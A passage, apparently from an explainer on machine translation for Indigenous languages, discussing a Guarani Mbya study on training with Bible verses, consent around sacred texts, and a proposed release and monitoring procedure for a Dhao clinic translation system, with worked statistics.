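| Both together | 32 | 50 |

Training on the verses alone worked less well for secular sentences than training on half as many secular pairs, but adding the verses to the secular pairs raised the score by 7 points. Adding verses in related languages didn't help. A model trained on verses in 39 Indigenous languages scored 19 on the secular sentences, about the same as the model trained on Guarani Mbya verses alone.

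The secular text was also worth more per sentence. Raising the number of secular pairs from 1,500 to 3,155 increased the score from 20 to 25, or about 3 points per 1,000 pairs. At that rate, the developer would need

7 / 3 × 1,000 ≈ 2,300

more secular pairs to gain as much as the verses added. The true number is probably higher, since gains tend to shrink as a corpus grows. If the sentences averaged ten words, a translator working at 2,000 words a day could translate 2,300 of them in about 12 days. A developer with that much money has an alternative to the Bible.

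Domingues and colleagues then read all 300 secular translations from the model trained on both kinds of text. Two contained "Jesus". In one, "he killed three tapirs" had become "he killed three of the jesus". Another 12 had wording that might come from the Bible, such as "washed his feet", for a total of 14, or 4.7%. Some of the 12 are doubtful, including one that the team flagged for the word "bagel". The model trained without verses had also produced possibly biblical wording for one sentence, "has a lot of faith in him". The team reports no matching count for that model, so we can't tell how many of the 12 came from the added verses.

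The team calls the Bible "culturally toxic" in this setting because missionaries' translations are part of a history of violence and forced conversion of Indigenous peoples in the Americas. A stray "Jesus" in a hunting story can therefore offend people as well as confuse them. The team also acknowledges that the Bible is sacred to some members of these communities.

The paper leaves the decision about release to the language's speakers. If a community urgently needs a translator, the team would give the better model only to members who understand the risk, and would monitor its output. For the general public, the paper recommends releasing the weaker model, which was trained without verses, and improving it over time with text collected with the community's permission. A filter for religious words would catch "Jesus" but probably miss less obvious cases. The team did not publish its data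 or models.

### Sacred texts and consent

The practical reasons for training on the Bible are its quality and availability, and doing so also improved translation of secular text in Guarani Mbya. Hutchinson does not dispute such benefits but objects that researchers rarely consider what the text means to other people. Researchers mostly describe the Bible in their papers by its size and convenience, and seldom mention that it is a religious book.

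Some of Hutchinson's concerns arise before anyone trains a model. For instance, a developer who buys text from a missionary organisation may help fund its efforts to win converts. Hutchinson cites the Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua, who argues that Indigenous religions never competed with Christianity and Islam on equal terms, because missionaries sometimes made schooling and health care conditional on conversion. A clinic that introduces a translation system trained on scripture should know whether its patients remember missionaries imposing such conditions.

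Believers may object too, for instance if a machine mistranslates a text they hold sacred. Hutchinson notes that translating the Qur'an is controversial among Muslims, yet none of the surveyed papers that test translation systems on it discuss the ethics of doing so.

Other communities have adopted Bible translations as their own. Hutchinson gives examples of Indigenous people who used them to keep a language alive. The Mohawk community's customs about speakers who have died still apply to recordings of the Bible in Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language.

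An outsider therefore can't assume that the Dhao speakers who worked on the New Testament would consent or object. They might be pleased to see it help a clinic, or might regard this as a misuse. The developer has to ask them, even if the verses would improve the system by seven points, and also needs separate permission from the copyright holder. The developer should show the speakers how much the verses would help and what it would cost to collect other text instead, so that they can consider both when they decide.

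### A release procedure for the clinic

The developer should approve each of the clinic's intended uses separately. The table is an example for Dhao, with illustrative thresholds. The clinic and the speakers should agree on the actual thresholds before they see any results, because otherwise they may be tempted to lower the standard to fit the system.

| Use | Minimum result | Rule for use |
|---|---|---|
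| Appointment reminders | Date, time and place correct in all of 150 messages | Send automatically |
| Leaflets | Meaning correct in 80% of sentences | A speaker corrects every sentence before printing |
| Patients' messages | All of 150 urgent messages still recognisably urgent | Staff phone the patient if anything is unclear |
| Doses and warnings | None | A person translates them |
| Anything else | Not tested | The system refuses |

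The minimum for leaflets can be lower because a speaker corrects the draft. Even if all 150 reminders were correct, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 2%, so patients also need a phone number to call to check. A human translator handles doses because one wrong symbol can be dangerous. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (2026), which relays a BBC report, quotes a medical translator who saw an AI translation turn "micro" into "milli", which made the dose a thousand times too high.

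A system has to pass a separate test for each use, because an average score can hide a failure on leaflets, just as the Tangkhul system's overall score could hide poor results on conversation.

The system also needs a way to recognise unfamiliar input. A simple check is the out-of-vocabulary rate of each source sentence, which is 17% for "Keep this medicine in the refrigerator". With a limit of 10%, the software would show a warning for this sentence or send it to a person. The check misses familiar words that have a different meaning in the clinic, such as "tablets", so the developer should add a list of them. The developer should also add a rule to block input that repeats one word many times.

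The developer can test the warning on sentences whose translations speakers have already judged. Suppose 40 of 200 translations are wrong, and the software flags 50, including 30 of the wrong ones. It catches 75% of the errors, and 10 of the 150 unflagged translations are wrong, an error rate of 6.7% compared with 20% overall. Someone also has to check the 20 correct translations it flags. A lower limit on missing words would probably catch more errors but create more work. If the clinic has nobody to do that work, staff will learn to ignore the warnings.

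Finally, a group of Dhao speakers needs the power to stop a release. Morgan Gray, a Chickasaw policy analyst quoted by High Country News, says that a tribal nation needs complete information about an AI system and the data it uses, time to consider the effects, and the right to refuse. The clinic should therefore give the group the list of training sources, the results for each use, and examples of the worst errors before anyone announces a launch date. It should also pay the group's members and include people who don't belong to the church that produced the translation.

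A written agreement should also specify who owns the new translations and recordings. In 2022, according to High Country News, the Standing Rock Sioux Tribal Council banished a nonprofit that had copyrighted language material from Lakota elders and tried to sell it back to the tribe in textbooks. The agreement should also specify who answers complaints, as Hutchinson's questions about accountability suggest, and let the group suspend a use of the system after release.

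### Monitoring religious words in the output

Once the system is in use, software can check its output for wording carried over from scripture. Dhao speakers first list religious words, leaving out those with a common everyday sense. The software then compares how often these words appear in the output and in text of the same register that the speakers trust, such as leaflets translated by people. General web text would be a poor choice because, for a small language, it may itself be mostly scripture.

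Suppose the system's leaflet drafts for one month contain 50,000 words, 60 of them on the list, and the trusted leaflets contain 20,000 words, 6 of them on the list. The rates are

60 / 50,000 = 12 per 10,000 words, and 6 / 20,000 = 3 per 10,000 words,

so religious words are four times as common in the output. Chance could account for some of this difference. If the words occur independently, the approximate 95% range for the ratio is

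4 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/60 + 1/6)), or 1.7 to 9.3.

The whole range lies above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The range is wide mainly because the trusted text contains only six occurrences of listed words. With 200,000 words of trusted text and 60 occurrences, it would narrow to 2.8–5.7. Religious words cluster, since one leaflet may repeat a word ten times, so it is safer to count each word once per leaflet and compare the number of leaflets affected.

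A high ratio is a reason to read the sentences, but it doesn't prove a fault. Some translations should contain a religious word, such as a notice that the clinic closes at Easter. The software can set aside translations whose source sentence also contains a religious word, and a speaker can then read the rest.

A clinic that has just started won't have 20,000 words of trusted Dhao. The 300 leaflet sentences the developer commissioned contain about 4,500 words, so a rate of 3 per 10,000 would produce only one or two occurrences. Until it has more text, the clinic can compare translations with their English originals, since a correct translation of a leaflet about fever should rarely contain religious terms where the original has none.

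The word count will miss most other errors, such as a wrong number of pills. A speaker should therefore also read a random sample of the drafts every month, taken before anyone corrects them. If 5% of sentences have a serious error and the errors are independent, a sample of 50 sentences has a 92% chance of containing at least one. Patients' messages are private, so the clinic needs the patients' consent before storing or sharing any for this purpose.

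The clinic should also track how often the warning for unfamiliar input appears. If the share of flagged sentences rises from 10% to 30%, staff have probably started using the system for something it was never tested on, such as letters about insurance. The developer can then collect examples of the new text and test the system on them as a separate use, while the approved uses continue.
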